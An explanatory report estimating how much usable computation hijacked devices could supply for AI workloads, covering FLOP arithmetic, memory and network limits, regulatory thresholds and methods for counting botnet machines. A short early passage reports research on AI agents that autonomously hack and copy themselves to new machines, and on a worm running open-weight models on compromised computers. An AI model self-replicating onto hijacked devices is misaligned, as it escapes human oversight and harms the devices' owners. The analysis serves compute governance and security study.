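# How much usable computation hijacked devices could supply for AI

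## The question and the quantities it needs

A botnet is a set of computers or other devices that someone has infected with malware and controls as a group without their owners' consent. Any machine with internet access can end up in one, and *Network Security Modelling with Distributional Data* (2022) lists PCs, servers and household gadgets as examples. The operator sends commands through one or more control servers and has traditionally made money by sending spam, flooding websites with traffic or mining cryptocurrency. The largest botnets have included millions of machines, whose combined processing power might seem comparable to that of the supercomputers companies build to train and run advanced AI models. Estimating how much of that power an AI workload could use is mostly arithmetic with uncertain inputs.

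People were comparing botnets with supercomputers before the AI boom. In an August 2007 post to a cryptography mailing list, *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online*, the University of Auckland computer scientist Gutmann (2007) claimed that the Storm botnet had overtaken BlueGene/L, then the top-ranked supercomputer. He estimated that Storm had 1 to 10 million PCs and, based on a survey of computer gamers, that each had about 1 GB of memory. That gave Storm 1 to 10 petabytes of memory against BlueGene/L's 32 terabytes, and 1 to 10 million processors against 128,000 cores. He also wondered what Storm would score on LINPACK, the benchmark that ranks supercomputers. LINPACK measures how fast processors can solve one large system of equations together, exchanging partial results as they go. Home PCs on 2007 broadband would almost certainly have scored very badly, but you can't tell that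 from their total memory and processor count.

The forum post *Defense Against The Super-Worms* makes the same extrapolation for AI. It predicts botnets that run large language models across many devices, partly because people can already split a model between the phone, tablet and laptop in one house. But those devices share a fast local network, which strangers' machines in different cities lack.

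### Who asks, and why

Criminals have the most obvious motive, since they already sell the use of infected machines, though so far mostly for purposes other than computation. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the operators of Aisuru, a botnet of at least 700,000 devices, had turned to renting out the devices' internet connections to relay other people's traffic, some of it from mass data collection for AI projects. In July 2026, Morag (2026), a researcher at the security company Flare, described in *Mycelium Framework* the first underground advertisement he had seen for a botnet sold as an AI computing service. The seller offered no code or demonstration, and Flare found no other trace of the product. Part of the advertised capacity was stolen access to commercial models, which run in their vendors' data centres and add nothing to what the infected machines can compute.

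The evidence that hijacked machines can run a model at all is firmer. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the computers it compromised.

Developers might want hidden capacity to avoid rules that apply above a set amount of training computation, such as the EU threshold described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) discuss this risk as "compute structuring" in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, but their case is a developer who splits a run between several cloud providers without hijacking devices.

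The remaining worry is that AI agents could copy themselves to new machines on their own initiative, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes from worms that people release on purpose. The hardware such an agent needs can be modest. The largest open-weight model for which the paper gives requirements runs on two H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together rent for $5–8 an hour.

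The amount of computing power that would matter varies enormously with the purpose. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that ten V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017, would supply more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns it modelled would need, though it notes that nobody has fully shown that such small models are good enough for the job. The largest AI data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI.

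### Training, inference and the units

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that turns input text into a prediction of the next token (a unit of text a little shorter than a word, on average). Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Training finds the parameters. The computers run the model on a batch of text, measure how wrong its predictions were, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, adjust all of them slightly, and repeat with the next batch. Working backwards takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. According to Epoch AI, training DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 235,000 such updates.

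One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as a whole training run, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, confuses the two when it describes an EU threshold of 10²³ operations, a total for a training run, as operations per second. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a single chip at full speed would perform 10²³ operations in a little over three years. Performing that many every second would take about 100 million H100s, roughly six times the world's stock of AI chips as Epoch AI counted it in December 2025.

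Analysts express a mixed collection of chips as a number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, and uses 16-bit figures for chips that lack an 8-bit mode. Below, one H100-equivalent instead means 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The choice of precision matters little as long as both speeds in the division use the same one. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so dividing a PC's 8-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed roughly doubles the answer.

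### Three limits on a workload

The limit people usually quote for a processor is its peak speed, which real programs never reach. Utilisation is the share of that peak a workload obtains. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation for training in one of Microsoft's newest data centres, where the hardware was chosen for the task.

Memory limits a workload in two ways. First, it has to hold the parameters, and a model of 671 billion parameters takes up 671 GB at one byte each, far more than any home PC holds. Second, the processor has to read the parameters fast enough. Suppose a PC with a peak of 1e12 FLOP/s and memory that delivers 50 GB per second runs a model of 7 billion parameters at one byte each (all illustrative figures). Each new token needs roughly two operations per parameter, so the processor could produce about 70 tokens a second. But it also has to read all 7 GB for each token, and the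 memory can deliver that only about seven times a second. When the PC serves one request at a time, the processor therefore sits idle for nine-tenths of the time, so FLOP/s alone is a poor guide to inference speed.

Network bandwidth matters once several machines work on one model. In the simplest form of distributed training, every machine holds a full copy of the model, and all of them exchange their proposed changes after each batch. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek v3 this way over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about eight days for each exchange and about 5,000 years for the whole run. Researchers have cut the traffic by factors of a hundred or more, mostly by letting machines work alone for longer between exchanges, with some loss in the quality of the training.

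Researchers disagree about how far those methods can go. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers. A few months later, Epoch AI published a more optimistic article, which concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible even at frontier scale and that gathering enough machines is the harder problem. The two positions are closer than they look because the article covers small data centres as well as individual consumers.

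### The chain of factors

These limits combine into a single product:

usable FLOP/s = machines infected × share online at once × share with enough memory × peak FLOP/s per machine × utilisation × efficiency of the distributed method

"Online at once" means reachable at the same moment, which is always fewer than all the machines ever infected. "Enough memory" depends on the model and on how the operator divides that model up. The efficiency of the distributed method is the work a single data centre would need for a given result divided by the work the scattered machines need, so at 0.5 they must perform twice as many operations. The table works through the multiplication once, using invented inputs.

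| Factor | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 machines |
| Share online at once | 0.5 | 500,000 machines |
| Share with enough memory | 0.2 | 100,000 machines |
| Peak speed per machine | 1e13 FLOP/s | 1,000 H100-equivalents |
| Utilisation | 0.3 | 300 H100-equivalents |
| Efficiency of the distributed method | 0.5 | 150 H100-equivalents |

A million machines running at 1e13 FLOP/s each would equal 10,000 H100s. The four discounts reduce this to 150 H100-equivalents, or 1.5%, although none of them looks severe by itself. Over 100 days, the total would be 8.6e25 FLOP before the discounts and 1.3e24 after them. The 1e25 FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk lies between these totals.

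Errors in the discounts also multiply. Doubling all four discount factors would raise the result to 2,400 H100-equivalents, and halving them all would lower it to about nine. An estimate of this kind is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, so a published figure with two significant digits deserves suspicion.

The factors also depend on one another. Suppose that the 200,000 machines with enough memory are gaming PCs at 1e13 FLOP/s and the other 800,000 are small devices at 1e11. The average over the whole botnet is then about 2e12 FLOP/s. Multiplying that average by the 20% share with enough memory gives an answer nearly five times too low, because the average includes the small devices that the 20% share already excludes. Applying the gaming PCs' speed to all million machines makes the headline total too high. The calculation has to use the peak speed of the machines with enough memory.

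Scientists who borrow idle home computers have made estimates like this for two decades. Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, measured about 330,000 computers that took part in SETI@home, a search for radio signals from other civilisations, in February 2006. They calculated the number of machines by multiplying the rate at which new ones joined by how long each one stayed, 91 days on average. The hardware came to 535 teraFLOP/s (5.35e14 FLOP/s). The computers were on 81% of the time, and their owners' settings let the project compute for 84% of that time. Other programs took about a tenth of the processor time, and other volunteer projects a further 8%. The largest loss came from running every task on two computers to catch wrong or faked results, which halved the total. Together, these losses left 28% of the hardware figure, or about 150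 teraFLOP/s. The paper's conclusion says the pool sustained 95.5 teraFLOP/s and does not explain the difference.

Their formula treats the factors as independent. It has no term for coordination between machines, because each SETI@home task ran on its own. They do warn that hardware resources are "meaningless in isolation", and that processing power is useful only with enough memory.

### Hijacked, volunteered, rented and bought machines

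Almost everything researchers know about running AI on scattered machines comes from hardware whose owners volunteered it, rented it out or bought it for the purpose. Hijacked machines differ from all of these, so the results do not carry over to them unchanged.

Volunteered machines are the nearest comparison to hijacked ones. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, which describes the software that most volunteer projects use, multiplied 2 billion consumer computers by a peak of 3e12 FLOP/s each and got 6e21 FLOP/s. The 700,000 devices actually taking part delivered 9.3e16 FLOP/s, about 65,000 times less. Most of that gap is because few owners joined, but each participating device also averaged only about 4% of the peak speed Anderson gives for current models, even though he describes the participants as mainly modern, high-end computers.

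Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43e18 FLOP/s, the highest of any such project. Kryś and colleagues report that it then had about 280,000 GPUs (graphics chips, which also do most AI work) and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and they calculate that the GPUs supplied about 94% of the speed. They add that this speed should not be applied directly to AI, because protein simulation is such a different workload.

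Rented machines sit mostly in data centres, with large memories and fast links. Cloud companies record how customers use this hardware, and Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two specialists in the governance of computing power, cited those records when they told the publication Transformer that governments could still keep track of frontier training. Bought machines set the upper end of many forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that today's decentralised training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The lower figure is based on Folding@home and the upper one on Bitcoin, whose participants have bought about $30 billion of mining equipment. Neither figure is a forecast for botnets, and the upper one is barely relevant to them.

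An operator who hijacks machines gets whichever ones were badly protected. Aisuru's 700,000 were internet-of-things devices with little processing power or memory. The operator also loses machines when owners clean them or when investigators dismantle the control servers, which usually takes months to years according to *Zero Botnets* (2022). But a hijacker does not need to persuade anyone, whereas by Anderson's figures only 5–10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part. The hijacker may also be able to skip much of the duplicate work that used half of SETI@home's capacity, since owners who do not know about a task have no reason to fake its result.

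Hijacked devices can also include much better hardware than cameras and routers. The advertisement that Morag analysed was aimed largely at company servers. One server with eight H100s has the same peak speed as 800 of the PCs in the worked example, and its chips exchange data over links far faster than any home connection. Anyone estimating the capacity of a mixed botnet therefore has to work through the chain separately for each kind of machine and add up the results.

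## Work out how much computation AI workloads need

A botnet that is useless for one AI workload may be more than enough for another. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5e26 FLOP. That is roughly 30 billion times the computation an 8-billion-parameter model needs to generate a million tokens.

The table lists workloads from heaviest to lightest. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good answers, and fine-tuning adapts a finished model with a small amount of specialised text. Grok 4's total is Epoch AI's estimate, and the other totals are calculated from the sizes shown. The token counts for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are assumptions, because real runs vary widely.

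| Workload | Example | Computation | Memory for one copy of the model | Traffic between machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pre-training | Grok 4 | 5e26 FLOP | 32 TB if the model has 2 trillion parameters | 16 TB per update at that size |
| Mid-sized pre-training | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8e23 FLOP | 1.2 TB | 0.6 TB per update |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion parameters, 100 billion generated tokens | 2.6e22 FLOP | 512 GB to train, 64 GB to generate text | 64 GB for each new version of the model |
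| Fine-tuning | 8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 4.8e18 FLOP | 128 GB | None on a single machine |
| Inference, large model | 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion used per token | 9.8e16 FLOP per million tokens | 525 GB | Only text on a single machine |
| Inference, small model | 8 billion parameters | 1.6e16 FLOP per million tokens | 4 GB | Only text on a single machine |

The traffic figures for pre-training assume that every machine holds the whole model and that the machines exchange uncompressed 32-bit numbers after every batch.

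### Counting the operations in a training run

The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Rahman (2026) calls this the standard formula in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* For each token, running a language model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more.

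Training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 7.2e10 × 1.1e12, or about 4.8e23 FLOP. Covenant AI trained a model of this size on machines scattered across the internet. The same formula gives 6e22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens.

The formula gives far too high an answer for mixture-of-experts models unless it counts only the active parameters, the ones used for each token. These models divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token, so the other groups require no arithmetic. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the active parameters and 30 trillion tokens gives 5.2e25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch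 AI's list of large models. Using all 2 trillion parameters would give 3.6e26, about seven times too much. The error would be larger for DeepSeek v3. Counting all its parameters would give 6e25 FLOP, but Rahman gives 3.3e24, which implies that only about 37 billion parameters are active.

The number of tokens is partly the developer's choice. According to the widely used Chinchilla scaling law, a fixed amount of training computation produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the parameters then means doubling the tokens too, so the computation quadruples. For 72 billion parameters, the law suggests 1.44 trillion tokens and 6.2e23 FLOP, slightly more than in the example. Many developers use more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less computation to run afterwards. The estimated training computation for Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's 2024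 open-weight model, implies nearly 40 tokens per parameter.

The figures above cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Someone who follows a published recipe needs fewer experiments, but probably still some.

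### The largest known runs

Epoch AI's list, which dates from about mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 1e25 FLOP or more. The estimates vary a lot in precision. Meta published the size of Llama 3.1-405B and of its training text, so the estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP for that model is fairly precise. For GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated 2.1e25 FLOP from the number of chips and the length of the training run, and it rates that estimate as low-precision. Where developers have disclosed too little for either method, Epoch AI infers the computation from benchmark scores. When it tested this last method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

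The Grok 4 estimate is based on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. The estimate also puts the run at 246 million H100-hours. Dividing 5e26 FLOP by that time gives about 5.6e14 FLOP/s per chip. That speed is plausible, but it isn't an independent check on the estimate, because both numbers come largely from the same statements.

In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Companies may have carried out larger runs since, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and extending that trend from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 2.5e27 FLOP for a mid-2026 run. But newer models aren't always larger. GPT-5 came out a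 month after Grok 4, and Rahman quotes an Epoch AI estimate of only 6.6e25 FLOP for it, about an eighth of Grok 4's total.

### Frontier data centres and the world's chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the effective training speed of a frontier data centre at about 3e20 FLOP/s, using Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta as its example. That equals 300,000 H100-equivalents running without any loss.

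The figure already includes the 30% utilisation mentioned earlier, which is 30% of the chips' 8-bit speed, or about 60% of their 16-bit peak. Applying 30% to a PC's 16-bit speed would therefore skew a comparison between a botnet and a data centre, because it assumes only half as much utilisation.

Meta's experience suggests that 60% is a little high. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on around 16,000 GPUs for around two months. The GPUs were H100s, so the 3.8e25 FLOP used in training was about 45% of their peak 16-bit output over that time. Both the GPU count and the duration are rounded, so the result could easily be off by a fifth.

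According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 and 760,000 in May, when Meta's Prometheus site became the largest. At Epoch AI's assumed utilisation, Prometheus could perform about 4e27 FLOP in 100 days, eight times the estimate for Grok 4.

Epoch AI estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* database that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to service, about 16 million of those were running, or 12 million if they take six months. The database covers the largest designers of dedicated AI chips and doesn't subtract retired chips.

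That count excludes home computers and gaming cards, so a botnet's PCs would add to the world total, but only slightly. Even before any discounts, the botnet in the earlier worked example equals about 0.06% of the 16 million.

Botnets fall further behind AI chips every year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the TPUs it makes with Google.

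### The legal thresholds

Governments have also used training computation to decide which developers face extra requirements. The EU AI Act requires developers to carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. California's SB 53 applies above 1e26 FLOP, requires transparency and incident reports from developers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order in force from October 2023 until January 2025 also used a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, lowered to 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

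The next table lists these thresholds among the training runs and shows how long each total would take on a frontier data centre at 3e20 FLOP/s and on the hypothetical botnet from the earlier worked example. The botnet's million machines are equivalent to 150 H100s after all the discounts. All the times are calculated.

| Total | FLOP | Frontier data centre | Invented botnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model | 4.8e23 | 27 minutes | 37 days |
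| EU threshold | 1e25 | 9 hours | 2 years |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 19 hours | 4 years |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8e25 | 35 hours | 8 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6e25 | 2.5 days | 14 years |
| California threshold | 1e26 | 4 days | 21 years |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 19 days | 106 years |

Companies rarely train a model for more than six months, because the hardware and methods go out of date, so most of the botnet's training times are too long. A botnet ten times as large could reach the EU threshold in about 11 weeks if every discount stayed the same. The discounts might change, because a larger model needs more memory and more traffic between machines, and either can stop a run that has enough FLOP/s.

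### Memory and traffic during training

Training a model takes much more memory than storing its parameters. In 32-bit form, each parameter takes 4 bytes. Its gradient, which measures how changing that parameter would affect the model's error on the latest batch, takes another 4. The most common training methods, Adam and its variants, also keep running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. These averages, known as the optimiser state, take 8 more bytes. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, not counting the intermediate results stored for the backward pass.

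A model of 72 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.15 TB during training. At 4 bits per parameter, the finished model would fit in 36 GB, 32 times less. Storing all four numbers in 16 bits would halve the training figure, but using 4 bits is much harder because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Each update changes a parameter by a tiny fraction of its value, so rounding would wipe out most of the changes.

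A training run can't proceed without enough memory, but slower chips only make it take longer. Epoch AI makes this point about data centres, where training a bigger model mostly takes more time once the parameters and optimiser state fit in the chips' memory. Splitting the model across machines gets around the memory limit, but the machines must then send each other intermediate results for every batch.

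Even when every machine holds the whole model, the machines have to combine their gradients. Each machine sends about 4 bytes per parameter and receives the same amount, so one update of the 72-billion-parameter model moves 576 GB per machine. That takes about 21 hours over the home connection in the earlier DeepSeek v3 example.

Data-centre companies can build dedicated links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in which 23 sites train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each batch takes about five seconds, so to keep the delay below 5%, the sites have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second. That requires links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Laying and equipping the fibre would cost about $410 million, less than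 1% of the cost of the data centres. A botnet operator couldn't do the same, because hijacked devices in other people's homes depend on the connections already there.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Writing an answer takes two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes four. In the asynchronous version, the machines that write the answers use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so the machines that train it also have to run each answer through the current copy. This adds two more operations, for a total of eight. A 32-billion-parameter model that writes 100 billion tokens and learns from all of them would need 2.6e22 FLOP.

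The operation count understates how much of the work goes into writing answers. Memory speed limits this stage, so according to Epoch AI it takes more GPU time than the backward pass even though it needs half as many operations. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, more than 800 nodes wrote answers for a 32-billion-parameter model. The company discarded groups of answers that all scored the same, since the model can learn nothing from them. As a result, these nodes used four times as much computing power as the training nodes.

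This suits scattered machines better than pre-training does. A node that only generates answers needs no gradients or optimiser state, and a copy of the 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The node can also use a copy two to five versions old, so it doesn't have to wait for each update. But downloading each new 64 GB version takes about 85 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Epoch AI expects much of the computation in very large future runs to go to reinforcement learning and to generating training text, so this workload won't always be as light as in the example.

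Fine-tuning needs far less of everything because the original developer has already done the pre-training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.8e18 FLOP, or 80 minutes on one H100 at peak speed. That is a hundred-thousandth of the work needed to pre-train the 72-billion-parameter model. But at 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 128 GB of memory, and an H100 has 80 GB. People often reduce the memory needed by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small set of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model.

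### Inference needs memory before arithmetic

Large open-weight models need a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic they do. For example, a mixture-of-experts model might have 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token (illustrative figures, somewhat larger than DeepSeek v3). At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 525 GB. The machine has to keep all the parameters accessible because the active ones change from token to token. But it computes with only the active ones, at two operations each, which is about 1e11 FLOP per token.

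A million tokens therefore take 9.8e16 FLOP, which a single H100 at peak speed could perform in 98 seconds. If arithmetic were the only limit, the PC in the earlier worked example, at 1e13 FLOP/s, could produce about 100 tokens a second. But the model takes up 525 GB, so holding one copy would require seven H100s, or 66 PCs if each could spare 8 GB. The PCs would have to pass intermediate results between them for every token.

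The mixture-of-experts design does ease the earlier problem of reading the parameters fast enough, because the processor reads only the active ones, about 25 GB per token at 4 bits. A PC whose memory delivers 50 GB per second could generate two tokens a second if the model fitted in memory. A conventional model of the same total size would take more than ten seconds per token, because the processor would have to read all 525 GB. Data centres generate many more tokens from the same reads by answering many requests at once, so that one pass through the parameters serves all of them.

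Each request also needs its own memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written to avoid recomputing them. A hypothetical model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for each token would need about 1 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens. Long documents or many simultaneous users can therefore fill a machine's memory even when the parameters fit easily.

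Serving the public takes far more computation than running one copy of a model. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that over the year it used roughly half of its computing power for inference, serving around a billion people.

A small model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter and needs 1.6e10 FLOP per token. The trillion-parameter model needs only about six times as much arithmetic per token but 131 times as much memory.

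## Count the machines available at the same time

The chain of factors starts with the number of infected machines and the share of them online at once. A published figure for a botnet's "size" can mean any of four things:

- addresses seen: all the internet addresses from which infected machines made contact over some period
- machines ever infected: every device the malware reached, including those that owners cleaned or threw away years ago
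- machines infected now
- machines online at once

Only the machines online at once can compute anything, and reports seldom say how many there are.

Counts for Sality, a botnet that had spread between PCs since 2003, differ widely. Europol, the EU's police agency, linked more than 11 million addresses to it and put the operator's access at up to a million machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, the security company involved, reports that just over 15,000 machines remained when investigators cut them off from the operator on 31 August 2026. The address total is about 700 times larger. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, describes the 11 million as infected devices, and using that figure in the chain would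 overstate the result by the same factor.

Other botnets also infected far more devices over their lives than they had at any one time. SocksEscort, a service that sold the use of infected home routers, infected about 369,000 devices in total but had only about 8,000 in February 2026. Raptor Train infected about 260,000 devices over what the network company Lumen describes as four years of operation, and had just over 60,000 at its peak. 911 S5, which the US Justice Department dismantled in May 2024, has the largest total. Network Computing's *Botnets Are Evolving, But You Can Still Stay a Step Ahead* gives 19 million over about eight years, but this is again a count of addresses, not devices.

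The Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets had more than three million infected devices between them as of March 2026, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The press release does not make clear whether all three million were infected at the same time.

| Botnet | Addresses seen | Machines infected over a period | Machines at one date |
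|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | Over 11 million | – | Up to 1 million at peak, about 15,000 in August 2026 |
| 911 S5 | 19 million over about eight years | – | – |
| SocksEscort | – | 369,000 over its life | About 8,000 in February 2026 |
| Raptor Train | – | 260,000 over four years | Just over 60,000 at peak |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | – | Over 3 million together, possibly not all at once | – |

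### Why address counts are too high

Internet providers periodically change each home's address, so one infected PC can appear under many addresses. The frequency varies by provider. According to *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, by Böck, Levin and colleagues, Telefónica in Spain reportedly changes about 90% of its addresses every 24 hours. Two-thirds of Deutsche Telekom's addresses also lasted 24 hours, while Bell Canada's followed no regular schedule.

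Suppose each address lasts d days and investigators watch the botnet for T days. They will record every address assigned from d days before they start watching until they stop, a span of d + T days. A machine that is always online gets a new address every d days, so on average it appears under (d + T) / d, or 1 + T/d, addresses. Counting each address as a separate machine would overcount these machines by that factor.

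Böck and colleagues tested address counting on RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers keep plugged in at home. Each device has a permanent ID, so the researchers knew how many there were. Counting addresses gave 1.14 times the true number over one day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days. With an address life of seven days, the formula gives 1.14, 2 and 5, close to all three results.

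The seven-day average comes mostly from homes in Europe and North America, and botnets can have a different mix of providers. Böck and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Torpig botnet, which found that counting a day's addresses overstated the botnet's size by 36.5%, compared with 14% for the measuring devices.

The formula also becomes useless over long periods. A machine that changed address every week would use more than 400 addresses in eight years. The 19 million addresses of 911 S5 could therefore have come from about 45,000 machines that stayed infected throughout, or from 19 million machines that each appeared once. The true number is almost certainly between the two, but you can't work it out from the address total.

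Shared addresses cause the opposite error, making the count too low. All the devices behind a home router usually appear under one public address, and some providers put many customers behind the same one. In March 2012, researchers redirected machines in the Kelihos botnet to a sinkhole, a server that receives the connections they would otherwise make to the botnet's operator. Sophos reports that in the first few hours the sinkhole recorded more machine IDs than addresses, because some of the machines shared an address. It later recorded more than 430,000 addresses, by which time changing addresses were probably a larger source of error than shared ones.

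Address sharing may matter more for newer botnets. The U.S. Justice Department alleges that Kimwolf and JackSkid infected devices that a firewall would normally separate from the rest of the internet. If a home has an infected TV box and two infected cameras that share an address, counting addresses gives one machine instead of three. Böck and colleagues know of no way to tell apart devices behind a shared address unless the malware gives each one its own ID.

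IDs aren't always reliable either. Devices infected with Hajime, another botnet in the study, create a new identifying key each time they restart, so a device that restarts every night looks like 30 after a month.

### Which count to use for computing power

Researchers have mostly wanted to know how many machines a botnet has infected. Böck and colleagues found 14 papers that estimated botnet sizes, and 13 of them counted the different addresses seen in a fixed period, most often 24 hours. For computing power, the useful figure is the average number of machines working at any moment. Some methods that researchers criticise for undercounting infections give results closer to this average.

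The simplest of these methods takes the largest number of addresses active at the same time. With complete monitoring, it counted 99% of the measuring devices over a day. The researchers then simulated poor monitoring, or machines that come and go, by keeping each device in the data for a random 30% of hours. The count fell to 32% of the devices, which is a bad estimate of how many exist but a good estimate of how many were visible at once. The method gives the peak rather than the average, and its result is too low when investigators fail to see machines that are running.

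CARDCount corrects for changing IP addresses. It estimates how many addresses a machine on each provider's network would normally use in the period, then divides the number of addresses seen by that figure. It undercounts when machines are infected only briefly. Suppose seven machines are each infected for one day of a week, on a network where addresses last a day. Investigators see seven addresses, which CARDCount divides by seven to estimate about one machine.

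Seven machines that each work for one day do as much work as one machine working for a week, so they should count as one machine when measuring computing power. But CARDCount doesn't correct for machines that switch off overnight. In the 30% simulation, its estimate fell only from 98% to 95% of the true number, because a machine is counted if it appears just once under each address. Its estimates therefore need a discount for the hours when machines are off.

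### The largest botnet reported since October 2026

The largest new case appears to be XCPE. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes it as a backdoor that the manufacturer Videostrong built into Android TV boxes. Google announced on 2 November 2026 that it and its partners had shut down the control servers the week before, by which time more than 1.3 million boxes had joined the botnet. Invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Trend AI counted about 1.47 million infected devices between June and early October. The founder of Synthient, which took part in the operation, called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative" in an interview for Krebs's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

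Google also estimates that the operation cut off at least 10 million other devices. These weren't part of XCPE, so the two figures don't add up to a single botnet of more than 11 million. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains that other malware had infected them by other routes. Videostrong sold access to its boxes to criminal customers, who had collected the 10 million machines elsewhere. Google acted against the control servers of more than a dozen malware families, so no single operator is known to have controlled them all.

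Selling access this way also makes it easy to count a device twice. Customers loaded their own programs onto the infected boxes, and some of those programs relayed internet traffic for commercial services such as NetNut and Linkfog. A box with programs for both could appear in the totals for NetNut, Linkfog and XCPE. Krebs also reports that the FBI linked NetNut to a separate botnet of TV boxes, Popa. Adding up published botnet sizes to get a world total will therefore count some devices several times and miss any undiscovered botnets.

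### How long machines stay

Churn, the rate at which machines join and leave, explains much of the gap between machines ever infected and machines infected now. If a botnet stays the same size and a machine remains infected for L days on average, the number infected at some point over T days is the current number multiplied by 1 + T/L. This is the address formula again, with departing machines in place of expiring addresses. For example, a botnet with a constant 100,000 machines, each infected for an average of 30 days, will include about 1.3 million different machines over a year. Using that total as the botnet's available capacity would overstate it 13-fold.

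The average time a device stays infected varies widely. Mirai, a botnet of household devices that became famous in 2016, ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed the infection. Böck and colleagues cite a study in which most Mirai infections lasted a few hours. Attackers often reinfected the same devices, so a running total that counts each infection as new can exceed the number of devices that exist.

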